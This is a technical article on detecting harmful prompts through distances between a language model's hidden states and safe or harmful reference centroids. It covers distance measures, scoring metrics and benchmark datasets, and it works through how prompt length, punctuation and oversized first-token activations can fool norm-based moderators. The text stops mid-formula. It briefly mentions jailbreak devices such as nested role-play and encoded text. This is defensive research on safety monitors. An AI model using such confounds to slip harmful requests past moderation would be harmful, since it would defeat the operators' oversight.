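# Detecting harmful prompts by distance in a language model's hidden states, and the prompt-length confound

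## Hidden states, reference sets and the distances between them

Hidden-state methods detect harmful prompts before a large language model starts its answer, using vectors that the model already computes to process the prompt. A detector stores vectors from prompts that people have labelled safe or harmful, and flags a new prompt based on where its vector lies among them. The operator can then refuse the request or pass it to a stricter check.

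Engineers call this step input moderation. The more established tool for it is the guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned to take a prompt, or a prompt and its answer, and output a verdict. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, which was trained on about 87,000 labelled items (Rao, Han and colleagues, *WildGuard*, 2024). A good guard model is accurate, but it is another large model to host, and changing its policy means retraining it. Hidden-state methods need far less computation. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector adds less than 0.001% to the arithmetic of processing the prompt. The open question is how accurate these methods are, and in particular whether the distance tracks harm or something that accompanies harm in the test data, such as prompt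 length.

### From a prompt to one vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment for every token from that token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, then adds the adjustment to the token's vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. A hidden state, also called an activation, is one token's vector in the residual stream after a given layer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) examines Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers.

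A distance needs one vector per prompt. Many detectors fix a layer and take the last-token state, the hidden state at the prompt's final token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the final position is the one place with access to the whole prompt. Mean pooling instead averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens:

$$h_{\text{last}} = h_T, \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t .$$

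A less common choice, max pooling, keeps for each coordinate the largest value that occurs at any token.

These summaries are not interchangeable. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in four small chat models, using max-pooled vectors and, separately, last-token states. Both directions separated the prompts well, but they were about 73 degrees apart. Last-token states also depend on how the prompt is formatted. Chat models wrap the user's text in a template of special markers, so the last token of a templated prompt is one of those markers rather than the user's last word. On the same four models, switching to templated prompts raised the share of harmful prompts caught at a fixed false-alarm rate from 69% to 91%.

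One can use such vectors to train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. *Safety Beyond the Interface* does this with a small neural network. The distance methods fit less, only an average or two and sometimes a table of variances.

### Centroids and distances

A reference set is a collection of labelled prompts whose hidden states serve for comparison. Its centroid is the average of those hidden states,

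$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} h_i^{(c)},$$

where $c$ stands for "safe" or "harmful" and $N_c$ is the number of prompts with that label. Some papers write prototype or anchor for the same thing.

In thousands of dimensions, few vectors in a set lie near the set's centroid. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard normal numbers has a length of about 32, give or take 0.7, so it almost never lands near the mean, which is zero. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Trust The Typical* on 10,000 safe prompts, using 1,024-number vectors from a text-embedding model. The distances from the mean closely followed the theoretical curve, and most of the prompts lay in a hollow shell around the centroid. Calling a prompt "close to the safe centroid" can therefore only mean that it is no farther from the centroid than safe prompts usually are.

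Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

$$d_E(h,\mu) = \lVert h-\mu\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (h_j-\mu_j)^2}.$$

The double bars denote the norm of a vector, its length in the geometric sense, which has nothing to do by definition with the number of tokens in a prompt. Cosine similarity leaves the norm out and compares directions only:

$$\cos(h,\mu) = \frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

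Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Llorente-Saguer (2026) prefers angles in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, arguing that a hidden state's direction carries the meaning and its norm the intensity, and that Euclidean distance mixes the two. The claim about direction and norm is a widely held hypothesis about how language models store concepts.

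Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the reference data vary along it:

$$d_M(h,\mu) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies across the reference set and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula is equivalent to dividing each coordinate's gap by that coordinate's standard deviation and then taking the Euclidean distance. A gap of 4 therefore adds much less to the distance along a direction where prompts of the same class routinely differ by 4 than along one where they hardly differ.

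Different distance measures can classify the same prompt differently, as an example with two coordinates shows. The safe centroid is at (2, 1), the harmful centroid is at (6, 6) and the new prompt is at $h$ = (6, 3). Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 4, the second has one of 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Measure | $h$ and the safe centroid | $h$ and the harmful centroid | Verdict |
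|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √(4² + 2²) = 4.47 | √(0² + 3²) = 3.00 | harmful |
| Cosine similarity | 15 / (6.71 × 2.24) = 1.00 | 54 / (6.71 × 8.49) = 0.95 | safe |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 | √(0² + 3²) = 3.00 | safe |

Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance both label $h$ "safe", but for unrelated reasons. With only two labels, two of the measures had to agree. Cosine similarity gives "safe" because $h$ is exactly three times the safe centroid, so the two point in the same direction. Mahalanobis distance gives "safe" because the gap of 4 from the safe centroid on the first coordinate is only one standard deviation, while the gap of 3 from the harmful centroid is on the coordinate that barely varies. Swapping the two standard deviations would change the Mahalanobis label to "harmful", since $h$ would then be 4.03 from the safe centroid and 0.75 from the harmful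 one.

Doubling the point to (12, 6) doesn't change its direction, so the cosines stay the same. But the Mahalanobis distances, with the original standard deviations, become 5.59 from the safe centroid and 1.50 from the harmful one, which flips the verdict to "harmful". Halving the original point to (3, 1.5) flips the Euclidean verdict to "safe". A score is magnitude-based if it changes when a hidden state grows or shrinks without changing direction. Mahalanobis distance is therefore magnitude-based, even though it rescales by variance.

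Mahalanobis distance is also hard to estimate reliably. For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand prompts, and it has no inverse if there are fewer prompts than coordinates. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a stabilised estimate of the inverse and a single matrix for both classes. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector that follows hidden states while the model writes its answer, first compresses them to the directions of greatest variation and then fits a separate matrix to each class. "Mahalanobis distance" may therefore refer to rather different quantities in different papers.

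### Rules for flagging a prompt

With a distance in hand, the designer still has to decide what should count as suspicious. If both reference sets are available, the natural rule is to flag a prompt when it lies nearer to the harmful centroid than to the safe one, or more generally when

$$d(h,\mu_{\text{safe}}) - d(h,\mu_{\text{harm}}) > \tau .$$

At a threshold $\tau$ of zero, the prompt takes the label of the nearer centroid. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms but lets more harmful prompts through. Chrabąszcz and colleagues build on this idea. This approach requires examples of harmful prompts, and the quality of the comparison depends on how well those examples match what users will send.

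Other detectors use no harmful examples and flag any prompt that lies far from the safe prompts, $d(h,\mu_{\text{safe}}) > \tau$, or use some refinement of that test. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* uses 200 ordinary instructions as its reference set; Ganguly and colleagues use about 40,000. This approach is attractive because nobody can list every harm in advance. Ganguly and colleagues also argue that an attack has to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so it will show up as atypical. This is plausible for many jailbreaks, which are prompts engineered to get around a model's refusals with devices such as nested role-play and encoded text. It is much less plausible for a plain request for a poison recipe, which is natural English. A page of server logs pasted in by an engineer is harmless but may look nothing like the reference set. Distance from safe prompts measures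 novelty, and how well novelty indicates harm depends on which safe prompts the designer collected.

A detector can also check whether a prompt lies far from both sets by testing whether the smaller of its two distances exceeds a threshold. Suppose labelled prompts rarely lie more than 10 units from their own centroid, and a new prompt lies 40 from the safe centroid and 39 from the harmful one. The nearest-centroid rule classifies it as harmful, but a difference of 1 unit means almost nothing at that distance. Being far from both sets is a reason to distrust the comparison and send the prompt to a slower check, but it is hardly evidence of harm by itself. This test requires some boundary for each class. *TrajGuard* defines a radius that contains 90% of the malicious reference states, but uses it to choose layers and for analysis, not to trigger the alarm.

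### Scoring a detector

Each of these rules gives a prompt a score, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The most common measure of performance, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, so 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is chance. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe with 2,000 toxic texts by their distance from the safe mean, and got an AUROC of 0.733 with Euclidean distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance. The choice of distance can therefore matter a lot, but their vectors came from a separate embedding model, and the effect may differ for the hidden states of the model that answers the prompt.

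AUROC gives no special weight to the thresholds that people would use in practice. If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, a detector with a false-positive rate of just 1% would flag 9,990 safe prompts. Even if it caught every harmful prompt, only about one in eleven flagged prompts would be harmful. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag 49,950 safe prompts.

The other main measure is therefore TPR at 1% FPR, the share of harmful prompts that score above a threshold set to flag 1% of the safe prompts. A model can have a high AUROC and still do badly on this measure. When Llorente-Saguer ran guard models on the test prompts from the study of pooling, ShieldGemma reached an AUROC of 0.939 but a TPR at 1% FPR of just 0.304. In the imaginary service, it would catch 304 harmful prompts, miss 696, and raise the same 9,990 false alarms. The stricter measure is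 also noisier. That test had 750 safe prompts, so the threshold depended on the seven or eight that scored highest.

Papers in this field report several other figures, which makes their results harder to compare. Ganguly and colleagues give the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets the threshold so that the detector flags as many harmless prompts as the model itself refuses, which allows the detector and refusal to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught). F1 depends heavily on the proportion of harmful prompts, which varies greatly between test sets.

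### The prompts themselves

AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests written as direct instructions. Its usual harmless counterpart is Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions that researchers generated with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. This confound is especially serious for a detector that reads the last token of the raw prompt, because that token is a full stop in AdvBench and usually a word in Alpaca. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* strips the punctuation before taking any measurements.

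*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as questions about the best way to gut a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. Each prompt is a single English sentence phrased as a question, so the two halves should match closely in style and length. Llorente-Saguer's two papers, however, use only the safe half and compare it with AdvBench, so the safe prompts are questions and the harmful ones are instructions.

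WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has 92,000 labelled items, including harmful and harmless examples of both plain and adversarial requests. Rao and colleagues produced the adversarial prompts by combining plain ones with two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations, which will tend to make them longer. Three annotators labelled each item in the test portion, and they agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Majority voting and a further audit settled the final labels, but some apparent detector errors on this set are probably disagreements about what counts as harmful.

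WildJailbreak uses the same approach on a larger scale. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 82,728 adversarial harmful ones and 78,706 adversarial prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, along with plain harmless requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues test on a version with only adversarial prompts, 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless, so a detector that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.95. ToxicChat contains real queries that users sent to an open-source chatbot, labelled for toxicity by people and software together. In the same tests, only 362 of its 2,853 prompts are harmful, so flagging everything would score an F1 of 0.23.

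## How prompt length gets into the size of a hidden state

An informal experiment on Pythia-1.4B shows how the distance between hidden states can mislead. Pythia is a family of open language models trained for study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. This one has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The experimenter ran safe and harmful prompts through the model, mean-pooled each prompt's hidden states at every layer and compared the two groups. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.99 until layer 23, so the groups pointed in almost the same direction up to that layer. But the Euclidean distance between them was clear, and it peaked at 41.63 at layer 15. The safe prompts had larger norms until the final layers. They were also more scattered, with a variance of 0.62 at layer 15, compared with 0.27 for the harmful prompts.

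The experimenter inferred that refusal depends on amplitude and that harmful prompts converge on a compact region of the space. The source is an unreviewed post, the first entry in a learning diary. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with a language model's help. That rule is about prose, so the rejection is not evidence against the measurements. The bigger problem is that the write-up mentions no control for prompt length. Pythia-1.4B is also a base model, trained to continue text and not to refuse requests, so "refusal" is an odd name for whatever the distance measures.

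A more mundane explanation is that the safe prompts were shorter. This explanation depends on a peculiarity of transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models.

### The oversized first token

In many transformers, one token's hidden state is far larger than all the others because a few of its coordinates are enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these coordinates massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a single number in a hidden state whose magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an older Meta model, the largest reached 2,622 while the median was 0.2, and at most four of the 40,000 or so numbers for a short sentence qualified. If all 4,096 of a token's coordinates had a magnitude of 0.6, the level that only a tenth of them exceed, its norm would be 38. The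 largest activation alone gives its token a norm nearly seventy times that.

Massive activations usually occur at the first token, whatever word it is. They also behave like constants, with values that hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on a group of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their average values made no difference.

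The reason for storing them there has to do with attention, the mechanism by which a token's update draws on earlier tokens. Each attention unit assigns the tokens available to it weights that must add up to one. When no earlier token is relevant, models learn to put the weight on the first token, the only one that every other token can attend to. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found sinks in all the model families they compared, including in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and even when the input was random tokens. They also point out that the first token has nothing before it to attend to, so its hidden state is the same whatever follows. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2, the first token's norm rises sharply at the same layer where the other tokens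 start to concentrate their attention on it, around layer 2.

A model can function with such a large vector because each layer normalises its input, rescaling every hidden state to a standard size before using it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) observe in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the computation therefore depends much more on a state's direction than on its norm. A detector that uses raw distances in the residual stream picks up differences in norm that the next layer largely discards.

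Pythia fits the general pattern. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. The ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in the largest model. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and much weaker in the first one to three layers and the last one or two. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracked the first token's norm over about 7,500 maths problems in two Pythia models, one smaller and one larger than the 1.4B. The norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and in the smaller model the jump came at layer 5 on every problem.

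The sink isn't always the first token. McClendon and colleagues compared copies of Pythia trained from different random starting points and found that the sink's position varied between them. The argument about length still holds, because it requires only that the number of oversized tokens stays fixed as the prompt grows.

### What averaging does to it

Let $h_1$ be the first token's hidden state and $\bar r$ the average of the other $T-1$. The mean-pooled vector is then

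$$h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\,h_1 + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\bar r .$$

As the prompt gets longer, the first term shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ while the second hardly changes. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the first token's is (2000, 0) while every other token's is (0, 20). The first token's hidden state is then 100 times as large as each of the others, about the ratio that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give for LLaMA3-8B.

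| Tokens in the prompt | Mean-pooled state | Its norm | Sum-pooled state | Its norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (200, 18) | 201 | (2000, 180) | 2,008 |
| 20 | (100, 19) | 102 | (2000, 380) | 2,036 |
| 100 | (20, 19.8) | 28 | (2000, 1980) | 2,814 |

The 10-token and 20-token prompts contain the same kind of tokens and differ only in length. Their mean-pooled states are still 100 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, and the shorter prompt's state has the larger norm. The Pythia experiment found the same combination of a tiny angle and a large distance.

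This explanation also fits the other observations. Because $1/T$ changes fastest when $T$ is small, short prompts scatter more. In the example, prompts of 8 to 12 tokens have first coordinates between 167 and 250, while those of prompts with 18 to 22 tokens fall between 91 and 111. If the safe prompts were shorter, they would be more spread out even if they were no more varied in meaning. Massive activations also fade in the last layers, where the safe prompts no longer had the larger norms and the cosine dropped. A first token with a norm of 1,000 and groups averaging 12 and 24 tokens would be enough to produce the gap of about 42, though the norm and lengths here are invented.

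The experimenter's code averages over every position, including the first. Its function names match those of TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the library by default puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of each text, because attention heads often attend to the first position when no other position is relevant. If the experimenter kept that default, $h_1$ was identical for every prompt, safe or harmful.

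The experiment did not test this explanation, and some of the evidence fits it less well. The cosine was already above 0.99 in the earliest layers, before massive activations normally appear, so a high cosine between two groups of prompts does not by itself show that the first token is oversized. If an ordinary token's 2,048 coordinates follow a bell curve, the ratio of 2,350 for Pythia-1.4B implies a first token only about 35 times as large as the others. Replacing 2,000 with 700 in the example lowers the cosine between the two shorter prompts to 0.97. The cosine returns to 0.99 if the ordinary tokens point in different enough directions for averaging to halve their norm, which is plausible but would have to be measured.

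This explanation is easy to check. It is wrong if the safe prompts are longer than the harmful ones. If it is right, the pooled norm should rise roughly linearly with $1/T$, with a slope close to the first token's norm, and most of the gap should vanish when the average leaves out the first token (or the sink, if it sits elsewhere). Another test is to remove the coordinates that make the sink token's norm large. McClendon and colleagues found that three coordinates account for 99% of the sink token's squared norm in the fully trained Pythia-410M, although the coordinates differ between training runs.

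Length still affects the average slightly when the sink is left out. If each remaining token's hidden state is a shared vector $m$ plus independent variation with total variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared norm of the average over $n$ tokens is $\lVert m\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/n$. With both $\lVert m\rVert^2$ and $\sigma^2$ at 200, going from 10 tokens to 20 lowers the norm from about 14.8 to 14.5, or 2%. Real tokens aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but the effect is tiny compared with the halving in the table.

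### Sums and maxima

Sum pooling adds the token states without dividing by $T$. The sum points in the same direction as the mean, so every cosine is identical, but its norm rises with length, while the mean's norm falls. In the table, the rise is slow at first because the first token contributes a constant 2,000. Without an oversized first token, the norm would grow in direct proportion to length.

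The reversal is another way to test the Pythia result. If the safe group's norms are larger because its prompts are shorter, then summing the token vectors instead of averaging them should make that group's norms the smaller ones, unless the ordinary tokens' vectors point against the first token's. A real difference in amplitude between prompts of equal length would keep the same sign under either method.

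Max pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across a prompt's tokens, so adding a token can raise a pooled value but never lower it. The largest of 10 independent standard normal numbers averages 1.54, and the largest of 20 averages 1.87. Longer prompts therefore tend to produce larger pooled values in every coordinate, even if their token values come from the same distribution.

### The last-token state

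A detector that uses only the final token's hidden state does not divide by $T$. The norm of that state still varies, but the variation has less to do with prompt length.

Depth has the most visible effect on the size of a hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without shrinking what is already there, so, as Llorente-Saguer notes, norms tend to grow from layer to layer. The sink token is an exception, since its norm rises sharply in the early layers and falls at the end. This growth favours neither long nor short prompts within a single layer, but it means that raw distances from different layers can't be compared. If every state doubled in size between two layers and no angle changed, the Euclidean distance between safe and harmful prompts would double too. The layer with the largest gap may simply be the one with the largest vectors, so the Pythia peak at layer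 15 is hard to interpret without the typical norm at each layer.

Punctuation can affect a hidden state's size far more than depth does. In some models, including LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur on the first full stop or newline, and in a third group, which includes LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, they also occur on various delimiters and on words that carry little meaning, such as "and" or "of". The closing punctuation mark alone distinguishes most AdvBench prompts from Alpaca ones. If a one-sentence prompt ends with a full stop, that mark is both the first full stop and the last token. A detector that reads the last token of raw prompts in LLaMA2-7B might therefore separate much of the two sets by norm just by detecting whether a full stop is there. This is a prediction from the two findings, and no one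 has reported it as a result. Punctuation could also distort the mean over tokens, because a second token with a massive activation would roughly double the norm of a short prompt's mean if the two tokens' hidden states pointed the same way.

Whether the full stop is oversized can depend on whether the tokenizer adds a BOS token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B, the first full stop carries the massive activations when there is no BOS token, but not when the text starts with one. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Google's Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have no massive activations unless the BOS token is present. Two teams running the same prompts through the same model could therefore get very different norms if only one of them added a BOS token.

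A chat template ends every prompt with the same marker, so a prompt's closing full stop is no longer the final token. But template tokens can also have very large hidden states. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-14B, the two template tokens directly after the BOS token become sinks at the same layer as the BOS token and remain sinks for as long. A mean over the whole templated prompt then includes three huge constant vectors, whose contribution again shrinks as $1/T$. Some other tokens in that model have ordinary norms until layer 22 and then approach the BOS token's norm, so a position with an ordinary norm at one layer may have a very large one at another. Not every model has tokens whose norms grow this late.

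A token's position seems to have little effect on the norm of its hidden state after the first few tokens, at least in Llama and Qwen models. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much norms vary three-quarters of the way through seven models, using text from ten sources. In the six Llama and Qwen models, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 6% and 9% for the last token of the prompt, but between 126% and 479% for all the prompt's tokens together, because these include the first token. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the norms of generated tokens were nearly the same at every position. These results don't directly compare last-token norms for short and long prompts, but they make a strong effect of length unlikely.

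In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, last-token norms had a coefficient of variation of 53% on average, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is its architecture, which also normalises what each layer adds. In such a model, scores based on magnitude are subject to much more irrelevant variation.

The norm varies only a little in the other models, but enough to affect distances noticeably. Two states that point the same way but have norms of 92 and 108 are 16 apart, about as far apart as two states with norms of 100 whose directions differ by 9 degrees. Probes that use only the norm, and prompts matched in length, can test whether this variation tracks harm, length or neither.

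### What each score inherits from the norm

How much a change in norm affects a detector depends on its formula. Expanding the squared Euclidean distance to a single centroid gives

$$\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 .$$

The squared norm of $h$ appears as a separate term, so it directly affects a detector that measures only the distance from safe prompts. For a fixed direction of $h$, that distance is smallest at one particular norm and grows on either side of it. Suppose the safe centroid is (200, 18), the mean-pooled state of a 10-token prompt in the example. A 20-token prompt of the same kind lies 100 away and a 40-token prompt 150 away, while a 5-token prompt, at (400, 16), lies 200 away. No prompt longer than 10 tokens can be much more than 200 away, because the first coordinate can't fall below zero. Such a detector would flag unusually long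 prompts as anomalous, and very short ones even more readily. A reference set with a wide range of lengths would give a looser threshold, but the detector would then miss harmful prompts that deviate by less.

With two centroids, the squared norm cancels:

$$\lVert h-\mu_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2 = 2\,h\cdot(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}}) + \lVert\mu_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_{\text{harm}}\rVert^2 .$$

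The remaining score is the projection of $h$ onto the line between the centroids, plus a constant. This is an improvement, but the projection still doubles when $h$ doubles. If the centroids have equal norms, the constant is zero and the nearer centroid depends only on the direction of $h$. The score still grows with the norm of $h$, so differences in norm can change the ranking of prompts and therefore the AUROC. If the centroids have different norms, the norm of $h$ can also change which centroid is nearer.

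The example shows how badly this can go. Let the safe reference prompts all have 10 tokens and the harmful ones 20, so that the centroids are (200, 18) and (100, 19). For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the score works out at

$$29{,}963 - \frac{400{,}000}{T} + \frac{40\,(T-1)}{T},$$

which is zero at $T \approx 13.3$. The nearest-centroid rule therefore labels every prompt of up to 13 tokens safe and every prompt of 14 or more harmful. It would classify a test set with the same difference in length perfectly, though nothing in the example represents harm at all.

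Many detectors subtract ordinary distances instead of squared ones. At a threshold of zero the verdicts are the same, since whichever distance is smaller also has the smaller square. At any other threshold they can differ, because the difference of the distances equals the difference of their squares divided by their sum,

$$d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{harm}} = \frac{d_{\text{safe}}^2 - d_{\text{harm}}^2}{d_{\text{safe}} + d_{\text{harm}}},$$

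and the sum in the denominator also depends on the norm. This limits the damage somewhat. The difference can never exceed the distance between the two centroids, however large $h$ becomes.

The same algebra holds for Mahalanobis distance if both classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The quadratic term $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels, leaving $2\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})$ plus a constant. With a separate matrix for each class, as in *TrajGuard*, it doesn't cancel. The difference then contains

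$$h^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{\text{safe}}^{-1}-\Sigma_{\text{harm}}^{-1}\right)h,$$

which quadruples when $h$ doubles. Such a detector can be more sensitive to the norm than one that uses a shared matrix, even though it describes each class more faithfully.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the norm of $h$, but prompt length still affects it because pooling makes the direction of $h$ depend on length too. In the example, the angle between the pooled state and the first-token axis has a tangent of $(T-1)/100$, which gives about 5 degrees for 10 tokens, 11 degrees for 20 and 45 degrees for 100. The 10-token and 100-token prompts have a cosine similarity of only 0.77, even though they are built from the same token states. Normalising the pooled vector doesn't fix this, because averaging has already changed its direction. Normalising each token before averaging helps because it gives the first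 token the same weight as any other, and the 10-token and 100-token prompts end up about 6 degrees apart instead of 40. Leaving out the first token makes their pooled states identical.

The direction of a last-token state can also depend on prompt length. Gu and colleagues explain that some models add a position vector to each token's initial state, so position affects the state's direction from the start. Models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama and Pythia, instead use position to adjust how strongly tokens attend to each other. Attention can still carry information about length to the final token, but only through what the model computes from the rest of the prompt.

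## Distance to safe and unsafe averages: the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator

Chrabąszcz and colleagues developed the two-centroid rule into a full detector, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. MLPM uses the last token's hidden states, so its averages exclude the first token's oversized states, but its score still depends on the norm of the hidden state.

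### Earlier versions

Before MLPM, detectors already compared prompts with stored harmful examples. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToxicDetector, which uses one-sentence descriptions, written by GPT-4o, of what makes sample prompts toxic. At every layer, ToxicDetector multiplies a new prompt's last-token state by that of each description, coordinate by coordinate, and feeds the products to a neural network with about 300 million parameters. The products for one description add up to the inner product of the two states, which isn't corrected for their norms, so the network's input depends on their magnitudes. Averaged over seven language models, ToxicDetector was 97.6% accurate with 1.9% false positives. But the harmless prompts came from real users' ChatGPT conversations and the toxic ones from research benchmarks,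 and the network was trained on half of this same collection, so it could have learned to tell the sources apart.

The first version of the MLPM paper, *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but…* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025), trained a small neural network on the last-token state after Mistral-7B's final layer instead of using distances. The network classified 87% of WildJailbreak test prompts correctly, compared with 56% for Llama Guard, and wrongly flagged 1% of a set of exam questions. A larger network that read every token's state reached 95% on WildJailbreak but flagged 15% of the exam questions.

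Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) added Mahalanobis distance in the July 2025 revision of *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, where they proposed the Latent Prototype Moderator. They describe it as training-free because it needs only averages and a covariance matrix. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) extends it by combining layers with weights that must be learned.

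### The calculation

The main experiments use the training portion of WildGuardMix as the reference set. At every layer $\ell$ of the language model, the last-token states of these prompts give a safe centroid $\mu_{\text{safe},\ell}$, a harmful centroid $\mu_{\text{harm},\ell}$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ shared by both classes. A new prompt with state $h_\ell$ has two Mahalanobis distances per layer, $d_{\text{safe},\ell}$ to the safe centroid and $d_{\text{harm},\ell}$ to the harmful centroid.

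Gaussian discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, turns these distances into a probability. It models each class as a bell-shaped cloud around its centroid, with the same shape for both. If the two classes are equally common, the probability that the prompt is harmful is

$$p_\ell = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{harm},\ell}^2/2}}{e^{-d_{\text{safe},\ell}^2/2}+e^{-d_{\text{harm},\ell}^2/2}} .$$

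Chrabąszcz and colleagues omit the minus sign from their version. Without it, the more distant class would get the higher probability, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

The formula looks curved, but the boundary it draws is flat. Because the classes share a covariance matrix, the quadratic terms cancel, which leaves

$$p_\ell = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_\ell}}, \qquad z_\ell = \tfrac12\left(d_{\text{safe},\ell}^2-d_{\text{harm},\ell}^2\right) = w_\ell^{\top}h_\ell + b_\ell ,$$

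with

$$w_\ell = \Sigma_\ell^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harm},\ell}-\mu_{\text{safe},\ell}), \qquad b_\ell = \tfrac12\left(\mu_{\text{safe},\ell}^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\mu_{\text{safe},\ell}-\mu_{\text{harm},\ell}^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\mu_{\text{harm},\ell}\right).$$

This is a linear classifier, with one weight per coordinate plus a constant. Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, has the same form and differs only in how it computes the weights.

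In the earlier example with two coordinates, the safe centroid was (2, 1), the harmful centroid was (6, 6) and the standard deviations were 4 and 1. The weights are then (0.25, 5) and the constant is −18.5. The prompt at (6, 3) gets $z = 1.5 + 15 - 18.5 = -2$, which is a 12% probability of harm. Doubling its hidden state to (12, 6) raises $z$ to 14.5 and the probability to over 99.999%.

The last step combines the layers in a weighted sum,

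$$s = \sum_\ell a_\ell\, p_\ell ,$$

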